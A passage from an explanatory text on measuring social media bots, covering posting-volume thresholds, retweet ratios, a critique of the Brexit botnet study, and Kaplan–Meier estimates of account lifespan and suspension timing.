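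The main objection to the rule is that committed people exceed it. First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, a guide for journalists, noted that it sometimes flags prolific journalists. Fifty posts a day is one every 19 minutes over 16 waking hours, and a retweet takes only a few seconds. Shared accounts can reach fifty even more easily, since five employees need to write only ten posts each. Tavares and Faisal sorted accounts into personal accounts, accounts managed by teams, and bots, using only the times of their posts. They classified about 76% correctly, so timing may help to distinguish accounts that volume alone cannot.

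A higher threshold would flag fewer people. The median Syrian core bot posted about 234 times a day, nearly five times the limit of 50, so a threshold of 150 would still have caught most weeks at that volume. But it would miss more of the bots that post less, and some purchased bots already stay under 50.

### Bots and people in labelled data

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared 1,045 Twitter accounts labelled as bots with 1,387 labelled as human. The bots averaged 25.7 posts a day over their lifetimes and the humans 4.8. That looks like a large gap, but the standard deviations were 141.3 and 21.0. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two means in units of their typical standard deviation, was only 0.21:

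d = (25.7 − 4.8) ÷ √((141.3² + 21.0²) ÷ 2) ≈ 0.21

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

This is because posting rates have heavy tails, with a few accounts posting vastly more than the rest. A group of 99 bots that post 11.5 times a day and one that posts 1,432 times would have almost exactly the mean and standard deviation that Katyal reports for the bots. Removing that one account would cut the mean by more than half. Volume may therefore still be useful despite the small d. Katyal found that the groups separated more cleanly on a logarithmic scale, which compresses the extreme values. Even so, volume was a minor feature in the best classifier, with about a quarter of the importance of account age.

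The data also have limitations. They date from 2017 and 2018, when Twitter did not yet sell verified badges, and 46% of the humans had one. The humans had also gained an average of 741 followers a day. Many of them must have been celebrities or other public figures, so the comparison is weak evidence of how bots differ from ordinary users. People assigned the labels by reviewing profiles, and if they took frequent posting as a sign of automation, post volume influenced the labels it was then used to predict.

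Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft, in *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users*, controlled for fame by comparing accounts of similar popularity. Four people labelled each of 3,536 accounts from April 2016. Automated accounts posted significantly more often than humans among accounts with about 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million followers. The difference was not significant among accounts with at least 9 million followers, though there were only 50 of these. Even where the averages differ significantly, the two groups may overlap a great deal. The comparison may also be partly circular, since the labellers mentioned features like posting frequency as strong signs of automation. The researchers discarded suspended accounts, so the most aggressive bots may be missing.

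In a much larger study, Ng and Carley also found that bots posted more than humans, and this held in all seven events they examined. However, they labelled accounts using a detector, and detectors commonly use account activity as evidence.

Even if bots post more on average, most busy accounts may be human, because there are so many more humans. *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics* (Pozzana and Ferrara, 2018) divides tweets about the 2017 French presidential election into sessions, which end when an account has been silent for an hour. Bots were more likely than humans to have long sessions. Sessions of 20 to 25 posts made up about 0.6% of the bots' sessions and 0.5% of the humans', but 1,500 of these sessions came from bots and 13,000 from humans. Flagging every session of that length would have caught nearly nine human sessions for each bot session. The labels came from Botometer,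 so the exact ratio is uncertain, but it would take a very large number of labelling errors to reverse it.

All four comparisons use accounts observed between 2016 and 2021. Katyal altered old data to test how classifiers would perform on AI-written posts, because no public, hand-labelled collection of bots run by language models existed. It is therefore still unknown how much such bots post compared with human users.

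## Retweet ratios and who is being retweeted

An account that posts 1,640 times a week may be a core bot, a newsroom or a fan of a pop group. Researchers can use its retweets to help tell which it is, but they need to check whom it retweets as well as how often.

### Three ratios

The calculation needs three counts over the same period. Let n be the number of posts an account makes, r the number of retweets among them, and b the number of those retweets that repeat fellow bots. The retweet share is then r/n and the bot-directed share is b/r. The other ratio from the Syrian study, b/n, is the product of the two:

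b/n = (r/n) × (b/r)

The accounts in this table are hypothetical, though the core bot is close to the Syrian medians.

| Account | n | r | b | r/n | b/n | b/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core bot | 1,640 | 780 | 772 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Fan of a pop group | 1,640 | 780 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Quiet resident | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Generator | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

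The core bot and the fan have the same weekly volume and retweet share. The fan mostly retweets the group and other fans, but has also retweeted four of the botnet's posts without knowing they came from a botnet. Only the ratios that include b distinguish the two accounts.

*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) sorted Twitter accounts into ten clusters by behaviour, and one of the mostly human clusters consisted of people who did little except retweet. The paper's detector sometimes mistook unusually active humans, who tended to retweet a lot, for bots. A person who only retweets would have a higher retweet share than one set of purchased bots, whose share was 91%.

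The ratio b/n is harder to interpret than b/r because a value of 0.09 could describe an account that seldom retweets but only retweets the botnet, or one that posts almost nothing but retweets, about one in eleven of which are of the botnet.

All three ratios are unreliable when the counts are small. An account with a single retweet has a bot-directed share of either 0 or 1, and the share is undefined for an account with none. Researchers therefore need a minimum number of retweets before they use b/r to assign a role.

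Twitter's data link each retweet only to the original post. If one bot retweets a newspaper and fifty others pass that retweet on, the data record fifty-one accounts retweeting the newspaper, and b is 0 for all of them. A botnet that promotes other people's posts can therefore be closely coordinated and still have a low bot-directed share.

### Retweets received

The three ratios cannot distinguish a generator from a newsroom, so a researcher also has to count the retweets an account receives (s) and how many of them come from bots (g). If the generator receives 26,000 retweets in the week and 25,000 come from the botnet, then g/s is 0.96 and each of its posts receives about ten bot retweets. A newsroom that posts as much and receives as many retweets might have a g/s of 0.02.

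Each retweet within the botnet adds one to b for the account that makes it and one to g for the account being retweeted. The totals of b and g across all members are therefore equal, but individual counts may be very uneven, with the repeaters accounting for most of b and the generator for most of g.

A high g/s shows that bots promote an account, but the account itself may not be a bot. A politician whose supporters buy retweets could score as high as a generator without being involved in the purchase. The researcher needs separate evidence that the account belongs to the botnet, such as the pause that the Syrian core bots shared.

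### Lists built from retweets

If the researcher lists the botnet's members by following retweet links, high values of b and g are partly built in.

Suppose someone starts a list with one football supporter, adds everyone that person retweets, then everyone those people retweet, and continues until no new names appear. Every retweet by anyone on the list then goes to someone else on it, so the measured bot-directed share is 100% for every account that retweets at all, even though the list may contain no bots.

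Researchers usually stop earlier, and then the effect depends on how many retweets an account has made. An account that joined the list because it retweeted a member has a b of at least 1. If that was its only retweet, its bot-directed share is 100%. For a core bot with 780 retweets, the minimum share is only 1/780, or about 0.1%. The joining rule therefore cannot by itself explain a share of 99% in a busy account. But Abokhodair and colleagues also began with clusters they had noticed because the accounts retweeted one another, so they had selected for high shares before calculating any.

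The best remedy is to build the list from other evidence, such as registration records or shared interruptions in activity. A second option is to build it from one month's retweets and calculate the ratios from the next month's. This removes the guaranteed link between the list and the ratios, but supporters who retweeted one another in March will probably do so in April too. Varol and colleagues drew their accounts from a stream of about 10% of public tweets because finding accounts by following links between them has known biases.

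### What chance would produce

The share of an account's retweets that go to fellow bots means little unless we also know what fraction of the available original posts those bots wrote. If that fraction is e, an account that picked posts at random would have an expected share of e. Over r retweets, it would retweet the botnet about re times, with a standard deviation of √(re(1 − e)).

Suppose that bots wrote 20% of the posts in the example. If the core bot chose posts at random, about 156 of its 780 retweets would be of fellow bots, give or take 11, but 772 were. One in five of the quiet resident's retweets was of a bot, which is the rate expected by chance, so there is no sign that the resident favoured the botnet.

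Dividing the observed share by e gives a ratio that is 1 at chance level. The core bot's ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.20, or about 4.95, close to the maximum of 5 it would reach if all its retweets were of bots. In the Syrian collection, where the botnet may have produced between a tenth and a third of all tweets at its peak, a share of 0.99 would be about three to ten times the chance level.

Real people retweet accounts that write in their language, share their politics and cover subjects they care about. A supporter of a small party will retweet other supporters far more often than chance predicts. A retweet rate above the random baseline therefore shows a preference but not common control. A better comparison is with ordinary accounts that post about the same subject.

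Mistakes in the list can change b/r a great deal. If 400 of the core bot's 772 botnet retweets went to the generator, and the generator was missing from the list, the core bot's share would fall from 0.99 to 0.48. Omitting a bot that nobody retweets would not change it. Wrongly listing a popular human raises the share for accounts that retweet them. If the pop group's official account were on the list and the fan had retweeted it 500 times, the fan's share would rise from 0.005 to 0.65.

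### The accounts that vanished after the Brexit vote

The best-known claim that a botnet had separate groups for retweeting bots and retweeting people comes from *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News* (Bastos and Mercea, 2019; first online October 2017). Bastos and Mercea studied about 10 million tweets posted between 10 June and 10 July 2016 that used any of 39 hashtags about the UK's referendum on EU membership, held on 23 June.

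Bastos and Mercea looked up 794,949 accounts that had tweeted about the Brexit referendum campaigns and could no longer find 40,031 of them (5%) under the same name. Of these, 26,538 had changed their usernames but remained active. Twitter or the accounts' owners had removed the other 13,493, which Bastos and Mercea called the Brexit botnet.

The 13,493 accounts had posted 63,797 messages, under 1% of the total and an average of 4.7 each. One account, @trendingpls, posted 2,474 of them, according to a press release from the researchers' university, City, University of London. The messages leaned towards leaving the EU. The word "leave" appeared in 31% of them, compared with 16% for accounts that stayed active, though "remain" was also more common, at 17% compared with 11%.

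Retweeting was one of the main reasons for calling the accounts bots.

| Accounts | Median retweet share | Mean retweet share |
|---|---|---|
| Still active | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Renamed | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Vanished | 1 | 0.63 |

Bastos and Mercea also reported that 54% of the vanished accounts had posted only retweets and no referendum tweets of their own. If more than half the accounts have a retweet share of 1, the median must also be 1, so the two figures are not separate evidence.

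The mean shows that the group was divided. With 54% of accounts at exactly 1, the other 46% must have averaged about 0.20 to produce an overall mean of 0.63:

(0.63 − 0.54) ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.20

So nearly half of the supposed botnet mostly wrote its own tweets about the referendum.

A retweet share of 1 is also unremarkable in an account that rarely posts. If 45% of an ordinary user's tweets are retweets, someone who tweets once has a 45% chance of appearing to do nothing but retweet, and someone who tweets twice has a 20% chance. The 13,493 accounts averaged 4.7 posts, but a few very busy accounts raised that average, so many of the others probably posted only once or twice. The hashtag collection also left out anything they wrote on other subjects.

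Bastos and Mercea found that one set of accounts retweeted active users and another retweeted other vanished accounts, with little crossover. Retweets between the vanished accounts peaked on 21 June, two days before the vote. Chains of retweets that began with these accounts also tended to spread faster than those begun by active users. Chains of 320 to 640 retweets finished one and a half to two hours sooner, but for chains of 5 to 20 the difference was only a minute.

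The researchers were cautious about how much influence the accounts had. Only five of the botnet's chains exceeded 500 retweets and none reached 1,000, while active users started 237 chains that exceeded 500.

A division into two groups would refine the Syrian scheme, in which the core bots retweeted almost only one another. But Bastos and Mercea did not publish what share of either group's retweets went to bots, or how that share compared with chance. The vanished accounts wrote so few of the tweets that random retweeting would pick them less than 1% of the time, and any group that mainly retweeted other vanished accounts would easily exceed that rate. Such a result would indicate a botnet only if the vanished accounts were bots.

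### Removal as evidence of automation

Bastos and Mercea described a process for identifying bots that combined disappearance with signs of automation. But they gave the same number, 13,493, for the accounts that had disappeared and for the bots, so disappearance alone determined which accounts counted as bots. The signs of automation described those accounts only on average.

Several of those averages would also fit people who joined Twitter for the referendum, retweeted a few posts and lost interest. For instance, 83% of the vanished accounts were less than about two years old, against 43% of active ones. The vanished accounts posted less after the vote, as would any group chosen because its members had left. Their average fell from 4.4 to 2.4 posts per account, which is not especially large compared with the fall from 4.0 to 2.6 among everyone else.

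The vanished accounts as a group had no daily rhythm, which is better evidence of automation. Active users tweeted more at some hours than others, following work and leisure. The difference suggests that software produced a good part of the vanished accounts' tweets, but it can't show how many of the 13,493 accounts were automated, because the busiest accounts contribute most to the pattern.

Accounts also often disappear. *This Account Doesn't Exist* (Bastos, 2021) reports that of 792,663 accounts that had tweeted about the referendum in the days before the vote, 155,157 (20%) were no longer available in October 2019. Twitter had suspended only 36,159 of these. If the losses were steady over the 40 months after the vote, about 0.5% of the accounts disappeared each month. The Brexit botnet was 1.7% of the accounts that Bastos and Mercea had looked up, which equals three to four months of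 losses at that rate. The true rate probably varied, but a botnet is not needed to explain the 1.7%.

Twitter explained what had happened to the accounts in January 2018, after a parliamentary committee asked about the study. Engadget's *Twitter told to dig deeper in Brexit interference inquiry* (2018) reported that the company had suspended 6,508 of them before the study came out, 99% for spam. Of the remaining 7,000 or so, 44.2% had been deactivated for unspecified reasons, and a small number were still active.

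In a review of their own study, Bastos and Mercea (2018), in *The Public Accountability of Social Platforms*, wrote that Twitter had acknowledged removing 71% of the accounts for violating its spam policies. That seems to be a misreading. The suspended accounts come to 48% of the total, and adding the deactivated ones gives 71%:

(6,508 + 0.442 × 6,985) ÷ 13,493 ≈ 0.71

Twitter confirmed a spam violation only for the accounts it had suspended, slightly under half of the total. Even those were not necessarily bots, since a person can send spam by hand. Bastos and Mercea conceded in the review that suspension was not direct proof of automation.

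*Bots and Trolls*, a later book chapter by Bastos, describes the botnet as 5% of the accounts that tweeted about the campaign and says that Twitter's moderators removed it. But the 5% in the original study included 26,538 accounts that had only changed their names.

### The case of @nero

Bastos and Mercea illustrated each of their two groups with an account they called a bot. @trendingpls retweeted only active users. Bastos and Mercea listed @nero among the central accounts of the other group, in which bots retweeted bots.

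@nero was the account of Milo Yiannopoulos, a well-known right-wing commentator. Bastos and Mercea confirmed this in their 2018 review and counted the account as a false positive. They acknowledged a second false positive, @steveemmensUKIP, which belonged to a UK Independence Party campaigner in Norwich and had been among the botnet's five busiest accounts. The method classified both accounts as bots because they had disappeared at about the same time as the others and had many connections to them.

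The two misclassified accounts, out of 13,493, were unusually important to the retweet network. Once Yiannopoulos is classed as human, retweets of @nero by vanished accounts no longer count as bots retweeting a bot. His followers may also have included many partisans whose accounts Twitter later removed. If so, people retweeting a celebrity would have looked like bots clustered around another bot.

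Bastos and Mercea argued that their errors were probably similar to those of other studies, where false positives and false negatives together came to around 26%. They took this figure from Varol and colleagues, who reported rates of 15% and 11%. These rates cannot be added, because one is a share of the humans and the other a share of the bots. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the overall error would be 13%. The rates also do not apply to the Brexit study, because they measure how well a detector using more than a thousand account features matched labels assigned by people.

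### Whom bots retweeted in the 2019 election

For *Brexit and Bots*, a later study of British politics, Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2021) collected more than 10 million tweets containing the word "Brexit" between 20 November and 23 December 2019, around the general election of 12 December. They used Botometer to identify bots and put suspended accounts in a separate class, because Botometer could not score them and Twitter might have suspended them for reasons other than automation.

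Before the election, suspended accounts were more active than ordinary users, while bots were less active, especially those that joined the discussion after a televised debate on 6 December. Bots rose from around 2% of users in the early weeks to 11% on election day, but many made only one or a few retweets. Bruno and colleagues could not tell whether these bots were new to political discussion or had previously tweeted about other subjects.

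The table shows where each group's retweets went. The second column appears to give each group's share of the accounts.

| Retweeting accounts | Share of accounts | To bots | To suspended accounts | To other unverified accounts | To verified accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 5.6% | 3.69% | 3.86% | 43.85% | 48.6% |
| Suspended | 8.58% | 1.18% | 7.55% | 48.35% | 42.92% |
| Other unverified | 84.51% | 0.72% | 3.45% | 54.11% | 41.72% |
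| Verified | 1.32% | 0.47% | 0.82% | 34.43% | 64.28% |

The bots directed 3.69% of their retweets at other bots. This is less than the roughly 5.6% expected if they had chosen accounts at random, but about five times the 0.72% that ordinary unverified users directed at bots. The comparison with ordinary users is more informative because retweets go disproportionately to well-known accounts. Verified accounts made up about 1% of the total but received more than 40% of every group's retweets.

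In 2019, over 90% of bots' retweets were of verified accounts and others that were neither bots nor suspended, whereas about 1% of the Syrian core bots' retweets were of accounts outside their botnet. Missing bots cannot account for the difference, because even if every suspended account was a bot, the share of the 2019 bots' retweets that were of other bots would rise only to about 7.6%.

The two figures measure slightly different things, however. Bruno and colleagues counted retweets of any bot, not just bots under the same control, and averaged over accounts that probably had many different operators. That average could hide a small botnet whose members retweeted only one another. The labels are also uncertain. Bruno and colleagues set the threshold so that roughly the top 7% of users counted as bots, and Farzam and colleagues' tests suggest that Botometer scores are too imprecise to label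 individual accounts.

The table also suggests why the group of vanished accounts in the Brexit study might have retweeted one another. In 2019, suspended accounts retweeted other suspended accounts about twice as often as ordinary users did (7.55% against 3.45%). The suspension rate was 23% in a pro-Trump community, 12% in the pro-Brexit one and 5% in the anti-Brexit one. People mostly retweet within their own community, so accounts that a platform later removes will tend to have retweeted one another even if nobody coordinated them.

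Differences in the bots' sophistication may explain some of the contrast with Syria. Varol and colleagues scored about 14 million active English-language accounts from late 2015 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (bot). Accounts scoring between 0.8 and 1, which they called simple bots, tended to retweet one another. Accounts between 0.5 and 0.7, which behaved more like people, tended to retweet humans. The scores partly reflected whom each account retweeted, so this result is not fully independent of them. But it fits the Syrian case, since that botnet made little effort to look human. A high share of retweets going to bots may be typical of crude botnets, in which case a low share is no evidence that an account is human.

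### Reposting the same post again

In all these ratios, each retweet counts as a separate choice. On X, where retweets are now called reposts, a user can undo a repost and then repost the same post, which puts it back into followers' timelines.

Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Attentional DoS*, measured repeated reposting of the same post in about 4.43 billion reposts made between April 2025 and March 2026. Their data covered posts that X classified as Japanese and that had drawn at least 1,000 reactions. They counted an account as a repeater if it reposted the same post at least three times. Repeats appeared in only 0.20% of the pairings between an account and a post it had reposted, and 8,685 accounts that had repeatedly reposted 100 or more posts accounted for 88% of those repeated pairings. The highest count was 4,437 reposts of a single post by one account.

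If an account reposts the same message repeatedly, its retweet ratios depend on whether the researcher counts reposts or distinct posts. Suppose an account reposts one message from another bot 20 times and 20 messages from people once each. Its bot-directed share is 20/40, or 50%, counting every repost, but 1/21, or about 5%, counting each message once. Reporting both figures would reveal the repetition. The Syrian bots may have done something similar in 2012, since each retweeted one tweet about eight times.

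Most of the repetition that Toya and colleagues found looked like commercial spam. They singled out posts with at least three habitual repeaters, and where habitual repeaters made up at least half of all repeaters. These posts were 9.5% of those with any repeater but received 83% of the repeated reposts. Weighted by reposts, 98% of this activity went to posts written only in Chinese characters, mainly promotions for money-making schemes and adult content, and only 0.4% matched political vocabulary. Groups of accounts with similar, template-like usernames repeated one another's posts, much as the Syrian core bots had.

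Toya and colleagues did not try to decide which accounts were bots, and could not have done so from repetition alone. The post with the most repeaters (18,874) was a convenience-store chain's giveaway that invited people to enter every day by reposting it. Hardly any of these repeaters showed the habitual pattern.

Repeating a post also did little to bring it new readers. Toya and colleagues compared posts that accounts had repeated early on with similar posts that accounts of equal reach had reposted only once. After seven days, the number of distinct accounts that had reacted was almost the same overall. The comparison was observational, so it can't rule out that people choose to repeat posts that are already doing poorly. The repeats also counted as reactions, so a post could look more popular without reaching more people.

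## How long an account stays active

Two core bots in the Syrian botnet could post at the same rate and retweet the same accounts but belong to different subtypes because one lasted two weeks and the other twenty-eight weeks. The term "lifespan" has been used for several different quantities. Measuring it requires only two dates, but researchers often have to guess when an account's activity ended.

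### Four measures of one account

Suppose an operator registers an account in week 1 and leaves it unused for 100 weeks. The account posts about an election in weeks 101 to 103, stops, and posts again in weeks 144 and 145 to advertise a cryptocurrency. It never posts again, and the platform suspends it in week 171.

| Quantity | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Age since registration, when suspended | 170 |
| Lifespan, from first to last post | 45 |
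| Active weeks | 5 |
| Time from first post to suspension | 70 |

A lifespan of 45 weeks would make this a long-lived bot by the Syrian limits, but its five active weeks would fall under the six-week limit for a short-lived one. A researcher who collected only tweets about the election would record a lifespan of three weeks. Time to suspension also depends on the starting point. Some studies count from registration, which would give 170 weeks here instead of 70.

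Abokhodair and colleagues report how many weeks core bots "survived", which could mean lifespan or active weeks. Their maximum of 32 fits both. A bot that ran from week 1 to the shutdown in week 33 had 32 weeks between its first week and its last, and it also had 32 active weeks if it was silent throughout week 20. The difference between the two measures is small for the Syrian core bots, whose one reported pause was short, but large for accounts that lie dormant between campaigns.

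### When observation starts late or stops early

An account's observed lifespan is censored, meaning it is only a minimum, if the account was already active when observation began or still active when observation ended.

In the Syrian study, a bot's measured lifespan could be cut short at either end. The two core bots already active in week 1 may have started earlier. Because of the shutdown in week 33, a bot that began in week 15 could not be classed as long-lived, however durable it was. It could not be classed as short-lived either, since that subtype covered only the first 11 weeks. Every core bot that began after week 11, apart from the generator, was therefore left without a subtype, which probably explains many of the 48 bots that had none.

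The shutdown in week 33 counts as censoring if the question is how long the operator would have kept the accounts going. In that case, the lifespans of all the accounts running at the time are minimums. They are complete if the question is how long the accounts ran before Twitter suspended them.

Censoring also weakens a comparison by Abokhodair and colleagues. They called their botnet exceptionally long-lived because an earlier study of 192 botnets of hijacked computers had found an average lifetime of 47 days. That study lasted only three months, so it could not have recorded a lifetime of 33 weeks.

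A more recent example comes from Moltbook, a forum intended for AI agents, which are programs that use language models and can act without a prompt for each step. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the forum's first 12 days, from 28 January to 8 February 2026. It grouped 15,082 accounts by when each first appeared, in 12-hour blocks. The mean lifespan fell from 85 hours in the earliest group to 0.7 hours in the latest. But an account that arrived in the last 12 hours could not have a recorded lifespan of more than 12 hours, so the mean would have fallen even if later arrivals were just as persistent.

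The median account lifespan on Moltbook was 2.48 minutes, mainly because 46% of accounts posted or commented only once, which gives a lifespan of zero. Price and colleagues could not tell which accounts were really automated, because the forum's checks on who was posting were weak.

### Estimating survival

Leaving out accounts that are still active would bias the result, because they tend to be the durable ones. Treating them as finished would also make lifespans look too short. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each account for as long as the researcher could observe it. It gives S(t), the estimated probability that an account is still active after t weeks:

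S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every time up to t at which accounts end

Here d is the number of accounts that end at that time, and n is the number that were still active and under observation just before then.

Suppose eight bots start in different weeks and observation stops in week 24. Five become inactive during the study, after 2, 2, 4, 8 and 14 weeks. The other three are still active when observation stops, after 5, 10 and 20 weeks.

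| Weeks since first post | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The bot that was still active at 5 weeks counts towards n in the first two rows and then drops out without lowering S(t). The estimated median lifespan is 8 weeks, when S(t) first falls below one half. Treating all eight bots as finished would give a median of 6.5 weeks, and leaving out the three active ones would give 4 weeks. The last row is much less certain than the others because it depends on only two accounts.

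The method assumes that censored accounts would have lasted about as long as others that reached the same age. This may be wrong for a botnet whose operator keeps improving the software, because most of the censored accounts will be recent.

It also requires the researcher to decide which accounts have ended, since nothing marks a post as an account's last. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025), which applies Kaplan–Meier curves to people on a Reddit forum, treats users as gone if they posted nothing in the last 30 days of the data, and as censored if they did. The paper repeats the analysis with limits of 15 and 60 days to see whether the choice affects the result. A limit of a few days would be risky for a botnet. It would have recorded every core bot as finished if the Syrian collection had stopped during the pause in week 20.

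An account's silence is even harder to interpret in a sample of tweets. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots*, used a 1% sample to follow Twitter accounts that members of the public had looked up on Botometer between 2020 and 2023. With a follow-up of 30 days, 28.8% of the accounts seemed to have vanished, but with 120 days only 14.5% did, presumably because more had time to reappear. Elmas later checked the timelines of 1,623 accounts that had been missing from the sample for about three months, and half were still tweeting more than three years after they had seemed to disappear.

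### Two botnets that posted for minutes

The gap between lifespan and age is largest for two botnets whose accounts posted for a few minutes and then remained on Twitter, inactive, for years.

Echeverria and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter*, found the Star Wars botnet by accident. In early 2015 they drew a random 1% of Twitter's account numbers, which gave them about 6 million English-speaking users, and mapped the 20 million tweets that carried a location. The map showed two sharp-cornered rectangles over North America and Europe. Tweets were spread thinly and evenly inside them, including over seas and deserts where hardly anyone could have been tweeting. They read the tweets from these places and found that many were random fragments of Star Wars novels.

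The accounts responsible had ID numbers in a narrow range, which Twitter had assigned between 20 June and 14 July 2013. Echeverria and Zhou trained a program to recognise the bots' vocabulary. They ran it on accounts in that range with similarly few tweets and followers, and identified 356,957 bots, none of which had tweeted more than 11 times.

Echeverria, Besel and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet*, noticed that the Star Wars bots had tweeted only in the first few minutes after registration. They looked for other accounts that had tweeted at least three times in their first hour and never again. When they plotted these by account number, they found the Star Wars bots, as expected, and a much larger cluster from February and March 2012. They narrowed this cluster to accounts that had tweeted only through Twitter's mobile website and had mostly posted links or mentioned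 other users, which left more than 500,000. These Bursty bots had averaged fewer than five tweets each, nearly all within two minutes of registration, and had sent spam and phishing links to over 1.3 million users.

Bursty bots were defined partly by a posting life of under an hour, so the finding is that nearly all of them stopped within two minutes. The brief activity of the Star Wars bots is also a finding, because their definition set no time limit.

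Neither botnet shows how long such accounts usually survive, because both searches took place years later and missed any accounts Twitter had already removed. The Bursty operator could have registered several million accounts and lost most of them on the first day. About 300,000 of the Bursty bots disappeared between September 2015 and September 2016, and Echeverria and colleagues confirmed that Twitter had suspended many of them. Twitter took more than three years to suspend those accounts, although their lifespans were only minutes.

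An account may also remain useful to its operator after its last post. The Star Wars bots had followed other accounts about 1.8 million times. Two-thirds of these follows went to accounts outside the botnet, with many bots following the same few users. If the operator was selling followers, the bots still served that purpose after they stopped posting, and a lifespan based on posts leaves out that period.

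### Time to suspension

Most accounts that Twitter suspends seem to go quickly, but the published figures measure different things.

Thomas, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect*, collected seven months of sampled tweets containing links and identified 1.1 million accounts that Twitter had suspended, nearly all for spam. The median time from an account's first sampled tweet to its last was one day. The study's abstract reports that Twitter suspended 77% of the spam accounts it identified within a day of their first tweet. But the researchers also estimated that Twitter caught only 37% of spam accounts. On that estimate, it suspended about 28% of all spam accounts within a day:

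0.37 × 0.77 ≈ 0.28

The campaigns could last much longer than their accounts. One, which earned commission through the marketing company Clickbank, used 16,000 accounts and ran for all seven months of the data, so it may have lasted longer. Another, for a pharmacy, used 2,200 accounts and ended within a day. The lifespan of an individual account is therefore a poor guide to how long its operator stays in business. The Syrian short-lived bots had a median lifespan of two weeks, which was not especially short by the standards of 2011.

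For *Badly Evolved*, Alfifi and Caverlee had access to every Arabic tweet from 2015, including those from 6.2 million accounts that Twitter later suspended. About 90% of these accounts lasted no more than 40 days from registration, though some lasted for years. Half were suspended after a single tweet. Alfifi and Caverlee contrasted that share with the 77% from 2011, and suggested that spammers had become more sophisticated or that Twitter's controls worked less well in Arabic. The comparison supports neither explanation, because the 2015 figure is based on the number of tweets and the 2011 figure on the number of days.

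Alfifi and Caverlee also studied 17,909 long-lived accounts that registered in 2015, tweeted in at least six different months of that year and were later suspended. Accounts registered after July could not qualify, so this definition has the same flaw as the Syrian one. They asked whether such accounts behaved innocently at first and turned to spam later. The accounts repeated themselves more towards the end, but their topics stayed much the same from month to month, which suggests that most had been doing the same thing all along without being caught.

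All these studies began with accounts that had tweeted. In *Twitter Newcomers*, Cola, Mazza and Tesconi (2023) instead found accounts as they registered. They worked out how Twitter generated account numbers and tested 1,000 likely ones every second. Between 15 April and 1 May 2020 they found 510,841 new accounts, on average 16 seconds after registration, and checked each one repeatedly for 21 days.

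Twitter suspended 24.5% of the accounts in that time, and 82% of these suspensions came on the account's 16th day. Most of the suspended accounts had no visible activity, and only about 1% of those suspended around day 16 did anything after their first day. Cola and colleagues thought that Twitter had probably frozen them soon after registration and suspended them in bulk later. If so, these accounts were unable to act for about two weeks before Twitter suspended them.

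Studies that use an account's last appearance to date its suspension can date it too early if the account was frozen first. Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022) used this method in *How does Twitter account moderation work* because Twitter did not publish suspension dates. In tweets about the invasion of Ukraine and the French presidential election in 2022, they found that accounts created during the collection and later suspended had a median life of one day in both datasets. If Twitter was still freezing accounts before suspending them, many of these suspensions may have come later.

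The median of one day also covers only suspended accounts. In the Ukraine data, Twitter had suspended 14% of the new accounts by 23 May 2022. A Kaplan–Meier estimate would include the other 86% as censored, and with so few suspensions it would probably not reach a median.

An account's disappearance from the 1% sample is not a reliable sign of suspension either. In August 2026, Elmas checked 2,500 accounts that had disappeared from the sample and 2,500 that had not. Twitter had suspended 11.0% of those that had disappeared and 13.3% of the others.

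### Why a life may be short

A bot may stop early because its operator was only testing a prototype or always meant to discard it, because the platform suspended it, or because the campaign ended. The lifespan can be the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

Comparing the accounts' last posts by calendar date and by age can help show why they stopped. If accounts of different ages all stop on the same day, a single event probably stopped them, such as a mass suspension or the end of a contract. If accounts registered on different days all stop at the same age, a fixed rule is more likely. That rule may come from the operator, as with the Bursty bots' two-minute limit, or from the platform. The accounts that Twitter apparently froze in 2020 also stopped posting on their first day, and they would be easy to mistake for disposable bots if they had not later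 been suspended.

An account's status is useful mainly if the researcher knows when it changed. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) describes a group of purchased accounts that were very active for a few months in 2017. The number of active accounts fell from 379 on 25 August to 17 the next day. Twitter had not suspended them, and the paper suggests Twitter may have restricted them in some less visible way. Twitter did suspend a second group, but the researchers could not tell whether those accounts had stopped before the suspension or because of it. Checking their status every day would have answered this.

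*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) combines the registration date of each bot that pushed false trends, its first and last attack, and whether the account still existed in February 2023. Many registrations on one day suggest that an operator created the accounts in bulk. If accounts with scattered registration dates start and stop attacking together, an operator may have bought or hijacked them instead. A hijacked account can be a bot for only a few months of a much longer life.

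If accounts stop posting because a campaign has ended, they should go quiet around some outside event, such as an election, and many should remain on the platform. They may also become active again. *Beyond Disinformation* notes that new accounts are costly, so businesses that sell manipulation reuse existing bots and change their personas to suit each client. A researcher who studies one campaign may therefore record an account as permanently inactive when only the campaign has ended.

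Prototypes are the hardest to identify from outside. Test accounts would probably differ from one another, for instance in how often they post or how they format their text, and later ones would probably look more like the finished version. Abokhodair and colleagues published no such comparison for the short-lived Syrian bots, their suspected prototypes, and did not say whether those accounts had been suspended or deleted. Deletion would have suggested that the operator ended the account, while suspension soon after the last tweet would have suggested that Twitter did, since it was already removing many spam accounts within a day.

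## Turning the measurements into groups

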